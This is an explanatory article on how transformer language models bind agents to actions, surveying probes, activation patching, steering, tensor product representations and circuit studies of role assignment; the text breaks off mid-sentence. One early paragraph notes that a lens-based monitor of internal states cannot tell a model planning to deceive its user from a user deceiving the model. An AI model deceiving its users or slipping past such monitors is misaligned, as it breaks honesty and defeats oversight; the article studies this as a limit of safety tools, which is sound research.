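# How transformers bind agents to actions and where role assignment breaks

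## What role assignment is, and how researchers look for it inside a transformer

Role assignment means working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Linguists and psychologists have long studied it in people, and more recently researchers have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. For example, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses test sentences built from simple bases such as "the lawyer saved the author". Each base also has a passive version, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and swapping the two people in both versions gives two more sentences.

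| | Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lawyer saved the author. | lawyer | lawyer | author |
| 2 | The author was saved by the lawyer. | author | lawyer | author |
| 3 | The author saved the lawyer. | author | author | lawyer |
| 4 | The lawyer was saved by the author. | lawyer | author | lawyer |

The agent is the participant who performs the action, and the patient is the one who undergoes it. Both are thematic roles, also called semantic roles, which describe a participant's part in the event regardless of the sentence's grammar. Subject and object are grammatical roles, which describe a position in the syntax. In an active sentence, the subject is the agent. In a passive sentence, the subject is the patient, and the agent follows "by". Sentences 1 and 2 therefore describe the same rescue with different subjects, while sentences 1 and 4 have the same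 subject but reverse who rescues whom.

A role-swap error is an output that has the right participants and the right action but swaps who did it and who it was done to. A model makes this error if it is given sentence 2, asked who did the saving, and answers "the author." Answering "the judge" would be a different mistake.

In many sentences, the meanings of the words are enough to show who did what. Only the boy can kick in "the ball was kicked by the boy", so a system that ignored word order would still assign the roles correctly. A test made of such sentences can't distinguish a system that uses grammar from one that guesses from word meanings, so Denning and colleagues used reversible sentences, such as "the chef was pushed by the painter", in which either person could plausibly do the pushing.

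### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Suppose that a model's internal record of a sentence were just the set of concepts present: {lawyer, author, save}. All four sentences give the same set. Turning each concept into a vector and adding the vectors up doesn't help, because addition ignores order:

v(lawyer) + v(save) + v(author) = v(author) + v(save) + v(lawyer)

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, illustrate the point with digits, since the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 are identical when treated as unordered sets. One fix is to treat every combination, such as "lawyer as agent", as a separate concept. This distinguishes the sentences, but the number of concepts grows with every pairing of a word and a position, and nothing marks that "lawyer as agent" and "lawyer as patient" share the concept "lawyer". A better representation would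 include binding, which records which items belong together, in this case a filler (lawyer) and a role (agent). One way to do this is with tensor product representations, which multiply a filler vector by a role vector.

The problem is much older than language models. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. If a network's units for red, green, apple and pear are all active, the scene could be a red apple with a green pear or a green apple with a red pear. In the 1980s binding became a central issue in connectionism, the school that modelled thought with neural networks. Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that ordinary networks still bind poorly because training fixes the routes along which information flows. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, compute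 some of these routes anew for each input, which is a reason to expect them to bind better.

The issue now also matters for AI safety. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which converts a model's internal state into a short list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. Safety researchers would like to use such lists to catch bad intentions before a model acts. But Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that the list is the same whether the model plans to deceive its user or the user plans to deceive the model.

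### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Dawlah and colleagues tested, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. Most work on the subject uses a picture from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a residual stream, a running vector from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. What one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If h is the residual stream and ℓ the number of the layer, the update has two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (leaving out a rescaling step) as

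h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector at the current token into one score, called a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The item with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three smaller vectors from every token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one token matches the key at another, the more weight the head gives that other token. The head then sums the values using those weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the query's token. Roughly, queries and keys determine which tokens the head copies from, and values determine what it copies. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the information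 at each token separately and can't fetch any from other tokens, so any link between "lawyer" and "saved" has to pass through attention at some point.

In a generative model, which produces text from left to right, attention lets a token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) applies this to the sentence "Tim loves tea". Information about "Tim" can reach the token "tea", but information about "tea" can't reach "Tim", because "tea" comes later. A model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking up information about tea stored at "Tim".

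The restriction is just as severe for roles. Sentences 1 and 4 in the table both begin with "The lawyer", so every vector at "lawyer", in every layer, is identical in the two sentences. Those vectors can't record whether the lawyer is the agent or the patient, and the verb is the earliest position that can. This is why Denning and colleagues took their sentence vectors from the full stop in the three left-to-right models they studied. Their fourth model, BERT, has attention in both directions, so the restriction doesn't apply to it. The restriction also means that a search for roles at the noun can fail even if the model handles roles well.

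### Probes, patches and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal vectors. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe for role computes w·h + b from a residual-stream vector h and predicts "agent" if the result is positive and "patient" if it is negative. Researchers fit w and b on labelled sentences, then score the probe on sentences not used in training.

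Dawlah and colleagues tested a probe for role assignment on Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Google's Gemma 3, using 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. They varied the construction and the order of the two nouns so that word order alone couldn't give the answer. Using the vector at the last token of the sentence, the probe was right 97.5 to 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was only 57 to 59 percent on the part of the vector that the Jacobian lens picks out, slightly lower than on a random slice of the same size.

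The probe that reached 98 percent may have learned facts like "the doctor is the agent" separately for each pair, rather than a general mark of agenthood. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the same token fell to about 28 percent, worse than guessing. They attribute the drop to the probing set-up, but a probe that had found a general mark should have worked on the third pair too. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a probe for grammatical category succeeds mostly by detecting which word is present.

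Activation patching tests whether a model's internal vectors causally affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends choosing two similar prompts that lead to different outputs. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, the source, and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the second, the destination, with one vector overwritten by its saved counterpart. If the output moves towards the source's output, the saved vector carried information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

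All the numbers in this small example are invented. The source prompt is "The lawyer saved the author. The one who did the saving was the", and the destination prompt swaps the two people. The measure is the logit difference D, the logit of "lawyer" minus the logit of "author".

| Run (invented numbers) | "lawyer" | "author" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, untouched | 14.0 | 10.0 | +4.0 |
| Destination, untouched | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
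| Destination, with the first full stop patched at layer 20 | 12.5 | 12.0 | +0.5 |

The patch moved D from −3 to +0.5, which is half of the possible move from −3 to +4 (3.5/7). In this imaginary model, the full stop at layer 20 carries some information about the rescue that later layers use in computing the answer.

Some patches have predictable results. Overwriting the opening "The" changes nothing, since its vector is the same in both prompts. Overwriting the last token after the final layer scores a perfect 1, but this is not evidence about roles, because that vector alone determines the next word.

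Even the score of one half could be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model tends to even out the two answers, which also raises D. They advise checking each answer separately. Here, damage alone could raise D from −3 to about 0, for a score of 3/7, or 0.43. But in the example "lawyer" gained and "author" lost, which looks more like a transfer of content than damage.

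A worse problem is that the prompts differ in word order as well as roles. In the source, the lawyer is the agent and also comes first, so the activation at the full stop might encode only that the lawyer came first. Using sentence 2, the passive, as the source would put the author first in both prompts while still changing the agent, but the sentences would then differ in length. A patching result can reflect any difference between the two prompts, so a careless choice of prompts can make a finding about word order look like one about roles.

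The direction of copying also matters. Copying a vector from a run that goes right into one that goes wrong shows whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way shows whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, real models contain backup heads, so two heads can sometimes each do the same job alone. Breaking one of them then changes little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

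Zhang and McCoy ran a patching experiment on OLMo-2-13B, an open language model. In the source prompt, a linguist sees a student, and a second sentence, in the passive, stops just before naming the agent. The destination prompt replaces the linguist with an actor. Patching changed the answer at the subject noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers, so information about that noun moves from where it first occurs to where the model has to produce it. But because the prompts replace one agent with another and never swap agent and patient, the experiment doesn't isolate the noun's role.

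Steering changes what a model does by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream, so that h becomes h + c·r, where r is a direction and c is the strength. Dawlah and colleagues fitted such directions for roles. On Gemma-3-12B, steering towards "agent" raised the log-odds that the model would name the chosen person by 0.94, steering the opposite way lowered them by 0.99, and a random direction of equal strength changed them by 0.01. These shifts probably don't show control over roles. Dawlah and colleagues computed r from the gradient of the answer's own logit, so a direction that only makes the model more likely to say "doctor" would also pass this test. A stricter test measured whether steering changed the contrast between sentences where the person is agent and sentences where the person is patient. On that test, the fitted direction had no larger effect than one fitted for somebody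 absent from the sentence. A separate check of their editing method failed on all three models, so the edit may also have been too weak to affect the role assignment.

### Circuits, and the difference between decodable and used

A circuit is a small set of attention heads, MLP layers or neurons, with their connections, that carries out a particular computation. Researchers usually look for one by patching components one at a time. They then test the candidate by disturbing everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the circuit is sufficient on the prompts they tried, but it may not be the smallest such circuit or do the same work on other prompts. A circuit for role assignment might include heads that respond to "was" and "by", a place where they write the result, and other heads that use the result to pick out the agent.

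A probe can show that information is decodable, meaning that it can be extracted from the model's vectors, but not that the model uses it. The model uses the information if changing it changes what the model goes on to do. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes experiments in which researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's vectors. Removing a property that a probe could extract very accurately did not always do much harm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

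In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses, but for truth instead of roles. They took a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's vectors into thousands of component features. Only 2 of the 16 features that lined up best with the probe were also among the 16 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The probe therefore relied on some features that the model used and others that made little difference to its answers.

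A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but patching had no effect.

This distinction matters for diagnosing role-swap errors. Suppose a probe recovers the right agent from a model that has just named the wrong one. An intervention is needed to tell whether the model assigned the roles correctly but failed to retrieve them, or whether the probe found information that no later layer uses, in which case the assignment itself could still be at fault.

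Some of the evidence on roles is hard to interpret. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined neurons that respond selectively to agents in four very small models (up to 57 million parameters). Switching those neurons off hurt the smaller models and improved the larger ones. Dawlah and colleagues found that in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at the noun cut accuracy on role questions from 99 to 74 percent, even though their probes could recover hardly any role information from that part of the vector. Removing a random part of equal size had almost no effect. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage. In Gemma-3-12B, the removal also hurt a control task about which person fits a professional description, so that result isn't evidence either way.

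## What a sentence's internal representation records about who did what

Word meanings often indicate the roles, so a probe can seem to detect roles when it only detects nouns that usually fill them. To separate the two possibilities, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, used sentences in which meaning and word order conflict, such as "the onion chopped the chef". For each layer of BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, they trained a small neural network to tell from a noun's vector whether the noun was the subject or the object of its verb. The training examples, 864 subjects and 864 objects, came from ordinary text.

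They then sorted the test nouns by whether the noun's meaning alone pointed to the right role. The probes were accurate from the lowest layer up when it did, as with a chef who chops. In the early layers, they tended to classify an onion that chops as an object, because those layers mostly reflected the role onions usually have. Accuracy on such nouns rose gradually through the first half of BERT's 12 layers and became high only after the middle. An average over all nouns would have hidden this, because nouns in typical roles are far more common.

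To check that word order was responsible, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object of real sentences, so that both versions contained the same words. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions. Whether a noun comes early or late in the sentence isn't enough to explain this. When the researchers shuffled the words, moving none more than two places, newly trained probes scored close to chance on nouns in untypical roles.

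Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) found a related effect in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*. They mapped BERT's vectors onto features that people associate with words, and the same noun came out as more agentive when it was a subject than when it was an object. But in active sentences with a subject and an object, the subject is usually also the agent, so neither result shows whether the vectors record grammatical role or agency.

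### Opposite meanings, similar vectors

Denning and colleagues used passive sentences to separate subject from agent. Their first experiment compared each of 94 active sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with four variants. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They measured cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors, which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

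| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Syntax | Closeness in all four models | Closeness in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same | 1st | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different | 2nd | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | 3rd | high |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | different | 4th | low |

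In every model, the sentence that swaps rescuer and rescued was closer to the original than the passive sentence that keeps their roles. This ordering held in 95 to 100 percent of sentence sets in BERT and 77 to 91 percent in Llama 2 (95 percent confidence intervals). These figures come from the last layer, but the pattern held across layers. The 117 human participants, by contrast, rated the passive about as close to the original as the paraphrase with synonyms, and the swapped sentence about as distant as the variant in which everything had changed.

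The comparison is harder for the models than it may look. If the original sentence is "The lawyer saved the author", the reversed sentence is "The author saved the lawyer" and the passive is "The author was saved by the lawyer". The reversed sentence and the passive have the same nouns in the same order, but the passive adds "was" and "by". On the surface, the passive therefore differs from the original in every way the reversed sentence does, plus those two words. Its vector would be closer to the original's only if the roles affected the vector more than the two added words did. They evidently don't, but the vector could still contain the roles.

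### Twelve constructions and one attention head

The second experiment looked for roles in any subset of the hidden units, the individual numbers that make up a vector. With only actives and passives, a classifier could cheat by checking whether the nouns had changed places and whether just one of the sentences contained "by". Denning and colleagues therefore wrote sentences in 12 constructions, including "the man gave the milk to the woman" and "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each construction came in two versions, with the man or the woman as the giver. With 50 sets of words, this made 1,200 sentences. (The person who gets the milk is strictly a recipient, but the paper calls this role the patient.)

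The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its input was the difference between two sentence vectors, and its output was whether the two sentences assigned the roles in the same way. The researchers trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, for all 66 possible choices of the two. Chance was 0.5, and most scores were below 0.6. The best layer, layer 5 of GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 0.59 and 0.67. Its score ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were tested, and it was no better than chance in nearly 35 percent of the splits.

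Attention weights gave better results. For each of BERT's 144 attention heads, Denning and colleagues collected ten weights per sentence for the attention among the verb, the two people and the thing given. They left out the other three models because those models lack attention from earlier words to later ones, which the analysis sometimes needed. The best head, head 5 in layer 11, scored 0.79, and its score barely depended on how much the two constructions differed.

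The human figure for comparison is 0.703, the share of participants who rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles. This is a loose benchmark because nobody had told the participants to attend to roles, and each of them compared pairs with different words. The figure reflects how much roles influenced their sense of similarity, and they could presumably have done much better if asked directly who gave the milk.

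The head's attention pattern is more informative than its score. The verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and so did the word for the thing given. The patient also attended more to the agent than the agent did to the patient. This held across most of the constructions, wherever the two people appeared in the sentence, so the head tracks something close to agenthood, not just grammatical position. Denning and colleagues didn't intervene on the head, so we don't know whether BERT uses this pattern or whether the head belongs to a circuit for roles.

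### Tensor product representations

A vector could contain the roles in many forms. The best-developed proposal is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out in 1990. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is a grid that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The representation of the whole sentence is the sum over its filler-role pairs:

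T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

This example uses two numbers per vector and leaves out the verb. Let lawyer = (1, 2) and author = (3, 1), and let agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1). The first column of each grid is the filler times the role's first number, and the second column is the filler times the role's second.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer ⊗ agent | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| author ⊗ patient | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
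| **Sum: lawyer saves author** | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| author ⊗ agent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| lawyer ⊗ patient | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| **Sum: author saves lawyer** | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

With these role vectors, the first column is the lawyer vector plus the author vector, which records who is present but not their roles. The second column is the agent's vector minus the patient's, so it changes sign when the two people swap roles.

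Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding. It needs, for each role, a vector u whose product with that role is 1 and whose product with every other role is 0. For the agent role this is u = (½, ½), since ½ + ½ = 1 and ½ − ½ = 0. Multiplying the grid by u takes half of each column and adds them:

lawyer saves author: ½(4, 3) + ½(−2, 1) = (1, 2) = lawyer

author saves lawyer: ½(4, 3) + ½(2, −1) = (3, 1) = author

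Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. At most two role vectors can meet this condition if each has only two numbers, so adding the verb as a third filler with its own role would require longer vectors.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses tensor products to probe a transformer's representation of an Othello board. Its probe learns one vector for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the three possible contents (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's), instead of a separate direction for each combination of square and content.

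A tensor product can fail to fit a network's representations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to reverse lists of letters, then replaced each network's vector for a list with one computed from a fitted tensor product. When each role gave a letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks still reversed at least 99.98 percent of the lists correctly in each of ten runs. The replacement worked poorly when every letter had the same role or when the roles gave only the position from the left.

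### Fitting the formula to language models

Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used all 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" that they could make from 77 occupations and five verbs. The target was the last-layer vector at the full stop. Because a model has no reason to store the grid in a form that people can read, they also fitted a matrix W and a constant vector b, which stretch, rotate and shift it:

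h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The roles were subject, verb and object. On sentences not used for fitting, the formula reproduced most of the variation in the vectors. The share it reproduced, R², was 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. The fit was closer for three models designed to produce sentence vectors for uses such as search, with R² from 0.90 to 0.94.

A fitted formula also yields probes without further training. Zhang and McCoy approximately inverted W, unbound the subject role, and picked the occupation whose filler vector best matched the result. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method identified the subject correctly 99.7 percent of the time and the object 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for ordinary trained probes in both roles. Guessing among the 77 occupations would be right about 1 percent of the time. The subject and object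 probes use the same set of filler vectors, which suggests that the model stores "chef" similarly in either position.

A test with missing combinations supports this. Zhang and McCoy removed every sentence that had one of seven nouns (such as "musician") as its subject or one of seven other nouns as its object, and fitted the formula to the rest. It then predicted the vectors for the missing combinations almost as well as for familiar ones, with an average R² of 0.95 versus 0.97. The formula could not have predicted "musician as subject" if it were unrelated to "musician as object". They ran this test only on the three models made for sentence vectors, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary language models.

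Their last test used the patching experiment in which an actor replaces a linguist as the subject. Instead of running the model on both prompts, they computed one prompt's vector from the other's by changing the filler in the subject role:

h(actor) = h(linguist) − W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

They then compared the effects of constructed and real patches at every layer and token position. The correlation was above 0.999 in all three models.

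The match is more impressive as prediction than as evidence of binding. Only the subject changes in these prompts, so the formula needs just one vector, W(f ⊗ r_subject), for each noun as subject. A list of these vectors, with no separate fillers and roles, would predict equally well.

McCoy and colleagues came closer to testing binding by moving a filler between roles. Starting from "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

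### Why both sets of results can be right

Zhang and McCoy read the subject almost perfectly from the vector at the full stop, but Denning and colleagues found little sign of roles there. The studies used different models, and Zhang and McCoy's are newer, which may explain part of the gap. Their measurements also differ in ways that would produce this gap even in a single model.

Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so whatever takes up most of the vector dominates it. Suppose that the vectors in the example above have a fifth number, 4 for an active sentence and −4 for a passive. The four relevant sentences are then:

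| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | (4, 3, −2, 1, 4) | 1.00 |
| The author saved the lawyer. | (4, 3, 2, −1, 4) | 0.78 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | (4, 3, −2, 1, −4) | 0.30 |
| The lawyer was saved by the author. | (4, 3, 2, −1, −4) | 0.09 |

The reversed sentence's vector is much closer to the original's than the vector of the passive, which has the same meaning as the original. Denning and colleagues found the same pattern in their first experiment. Yet unbinding the first four numbers still gives the right agent every time. Their first experiment therefore shows that roles make up a small part of the vector compared with syntax, but it doesn't show how accurately a later layer could read them.

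Their second experiment has a different problem, which neither paper discusses. The classifier had to judge whether two sentences match, and it saw only the difference between their vectors. Subtracting each passive in the table from each active gives four differences:

| Agent in active / agent in passive | Roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer / lawyer | match | (0, 0, 0, 0, 8) |
| author / author | match | (0, 0, 0, 0, 8) |
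| lawyer / author | reversed | (0, 0, −4, 2, 8) |
| author / lawyer | reversed | (0, 0, 4, −2, 8) |

The two reversed pairs lie on opposite sides of the matching pairs. A linear classifier computes a score w·d + b from each pair's difference d and labels the pair a match if the score is positive. Whatever w is, the scores of the two reversed pairs average to the score of the matching pairs. If the matching pairs score above zero, at least one reversed pair does too, so the classifier labels at most three of the four pairs correctly.

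This limit doesn't depend on tensor products. Let A₁ and A₂ be the vectors of a construction with the first or the second person as agent, and B₁ and B₂ the same for another construction. Then

(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) = (A₁ − B₂) + (A₂ − B₁)

The scores of the two matching pairs therefore always add up to the same total as those of the two reversed pairs. To get all four right, the classifier would need a positive total for the matching pairs and a negative total for the reversed ones, which is impossible. The test pairs of Denning and colleagues come in such groups of four, so the highest possible accuracy would be 0.75, even for a model that represented roles perfectly.

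For the attention heads, Denning and colleagues report using the same support vector machine analysis, but with the two sets of ten weights joined end to end instead of subtracted. This doesn't raise the limit, because a linear score is still one term for each sentence plus a constant, so the totals are still equal. But head 5 scored 0.79, and GPT-2's hidden units reached 0.995 in one split, so some condition of the argument must have failed in practice.

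The order of the sentences in each pair is the most likely explanation. The argument holds if the order depends only on the construction, and it holds on average if the order is random. But if the sentence with the man as agent, for example, always came first in reversed pairs, the difference would no longer change sign, and a linear classifier could succeed. A non-linear classifier could also exceed the limit, for example by using the length of the difference vector. The paper describes the classifier for hidden units as linear but doesn't give the order of subtraction.

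This detail determines how much the low scores on hidden units mean. If the order was fixed or random, a score of 0.63 is about halfway from chance to the highest possible score, and the test could not have shown that roles are easy to read. If the order followed the agent, the low scores would be evidence that the vectors don't encode roles the same way across constructions. The order doesn't affect the finding that head 5 attends more to agents, which comes from comparing attention weights directly.

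A more direct test applies a probe to one sentence at a time. Dawlah and colleagues did this, and their probe was about 98 percent accurate on sentences that included actives, passives, clefts (such as "it was the doctor who treated the nurse") and relative clauses. This wasn't a repeat of the earlier experiment, because it used newer models and tested the probe only on constructions it had been trained on. Still, it shows that a probe can read role information from the full stop when the syntax varies.

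Tensor products may also explain why that probe failed on new pairs of people. In the example, the second column is lawyer minus author when the lawyer is the agent, and author minus lawyer when the author is. A linear probe trained on this pair learns the direction lawyer minus author. For a chef and a painter, the relevant direction is chef minus painter, which may be unrelated. So the probe can fail on the new pair even if the model uses the same agent vector and the same patient vector for everybody.

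Reading out whether a given person is the agent, for any person, requires multiplying information about the person by information about the role. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tried a probe that can multiply, but they report its scores only for the part of the vector that the Jacobian lens selects, where it stayed near chance. The explanation is also incomplete, because unrelated directions would give accuracy near 50 percent and they found 28 percent.

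A general mark would be easier to read at the noun itself, where the vector mainly concerns one person. There, Dawlah and colleagues' probe transferred to new pairs with a modest 59 percent accuracy on Qwen3.6-27B. In half of the sentences, however, the model reaches the noun before the words that settle its role, so a probe that guessed on these and was perfect on the rest would score only about 75 percent.

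### Subject, first noun or agent

Zhang and McCoy's fits don't establish what kind of role the models record. They fitted only active sentences, so the subject was always the first noun and, with verbs such as "help" and "teach", also the agent. Relabelling the roles as "agent" and "patient", or as "first noun" and "second noun", would give the same fit. The high probe accuracy therefore shows that a model distinguishes the two participants, but not that it represents who did what.

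Passive sentences could show whether the vectors record thematic or grammatical roles. "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same filler-role pairs as "The lawyer saved the author" if the roles are thematic, but the author and the lawyer swap roles if they are grammatical. A researcher could fit a tensor product with each set of roles and see which predicts the vectors better. Suitable material exists, since McCoy and colleagues included passives when they fitted tensor products to seven language models. They warn, however, that a good fit doesn't prove that a model makes every distinction in the chosen set of roles. A formula with roles for every combination of subject, agent and position would fit well whichever of these the model used.

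In some active sentences, too, the subject is not the agent. Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, compared "this author writes easily", where the author does the writing, with "this passage writes easily", where the passage is what somebody writes. They asked models to label each subject as agent or patient, and the largest GPT-3 model they tested did extremely well. They looked only at answers, so the result shows that a model can draw the distinction when asked, but it doesn't show that the model's vectors contain the distinction beforehand. Swapping two nouns and measuring how a model's verb predictions change also tests only its behaviour.

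A causal test of role binding would have to exchange two participants, where the patches of Zhang and McCoy replace one. The formula for the exchange follows from theirs:

h(author saves lawyer) = h(lawyer saves author) − W((f_lawyer − f_author) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient))

In the two-number example, without W, this subtracts (0, 0) from the first column and (−4, 2) from the second. That changes (−2, 1) to (2, −1) and leaves the list of people unchanged. If the model then named the author as the rescuer after both active and passive sentences, it would be using a record of who did what that doesn't depend on the sentence's grammar.

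## Circuits that assign roles or do without them

If a model keeps a record of who saved whom, some of its components must write that record and others must read it. The best-known circuit study looked at a question that seems to need such a record. It gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, prompts like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

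The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, so a continuation such as "the" didn't count as an error, which may explain the gap.

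### Finding the recipient without a recipient role

The 26 heads in the circuit carry out a procedure that doesn't require identifying John as the giver or Mary as the recipient, though the task looks like a test of those roles. The procedure is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

First, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. Two other kinds of head produce the same signal in two steps. A previous token head copies information about the first "John" onto the token after it, and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to that token.

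S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and change the queries of the name mover heads so that these attend less to both Johns. The name mover heads, also at "to", copy whichever name they attend to into the output. On average, 59 percent of their attention goes to the right name. To check that they copy, Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

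Unlike the name movers, two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup heads start copying names only when the regular name movers are disabled.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to chosen later components without changing its other effects. They took the replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names, none repeated. The circuit did much better than a simpler candidate on tests for missing parts, but it failed the hardest of them. It also leaves the MLP layers unexplained, although the model can't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are disabled.

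The three-step procedure does not depend on "gave" or "to". This table applies it by hand to other prompts as well, to show what a model would output if it relied on the procedure alone. Only the first prompt is of the kind that Wang and colleagues used.

| Prompt | Output of the procedure | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary, the recipient |
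| When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by | Mary | Mary, the giver |
| Mary gave John a drink. John smiled. The person who got the drink was | Mary | John, the recipient |
| The lawyer saved the author. The one who did the saving was the | no single answer | lawyer, the agent |

The procedure gets the first two right even though Mary's role is reversed. It makes a role-swap error in the third because the recipient is the person mentioned twice. In the last, neither person is mentioned twice, so the procedure has nothing to remove. A model that handles all four prompts needs some other mechanism, and the circuit doesn't indicate what that might be.

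### Circuits for prepositions

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for circuits that handle roles as such. They studied Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and three sizes of Pythia (14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. Their prompts came in pairs that differ only in a preposition:

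- "The courier delivered the package to the", which "office" can complete (a goal)
- "The courier delivered the package with the", which "truck" can complete (an instrument)

They kept only the pairs that the model completed correctly both times. They then scored every edge, meaning every connection through which one component's output reaches a later component's input. Patching each edge separately would take far too many runs, so they estimated the effects with edge attribution. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

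score(u→v) = (z_u − z′_u) · ḡ_v

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the two prompts. The gradient ḡ_v measures how strongly the model's loss on the right word responds to a small change in v's input. The score approximates how much the loss would change if v received u's output from the other prompt. If u's output differs by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A gradient taken at a single point can be close to zero even when a large change in the input would affect the loss, so Aljaafari and colleagues averaged it over five points between the two prompts.

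The 200 edges with the largest scores formed the circuit. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives when only the circuit is active:

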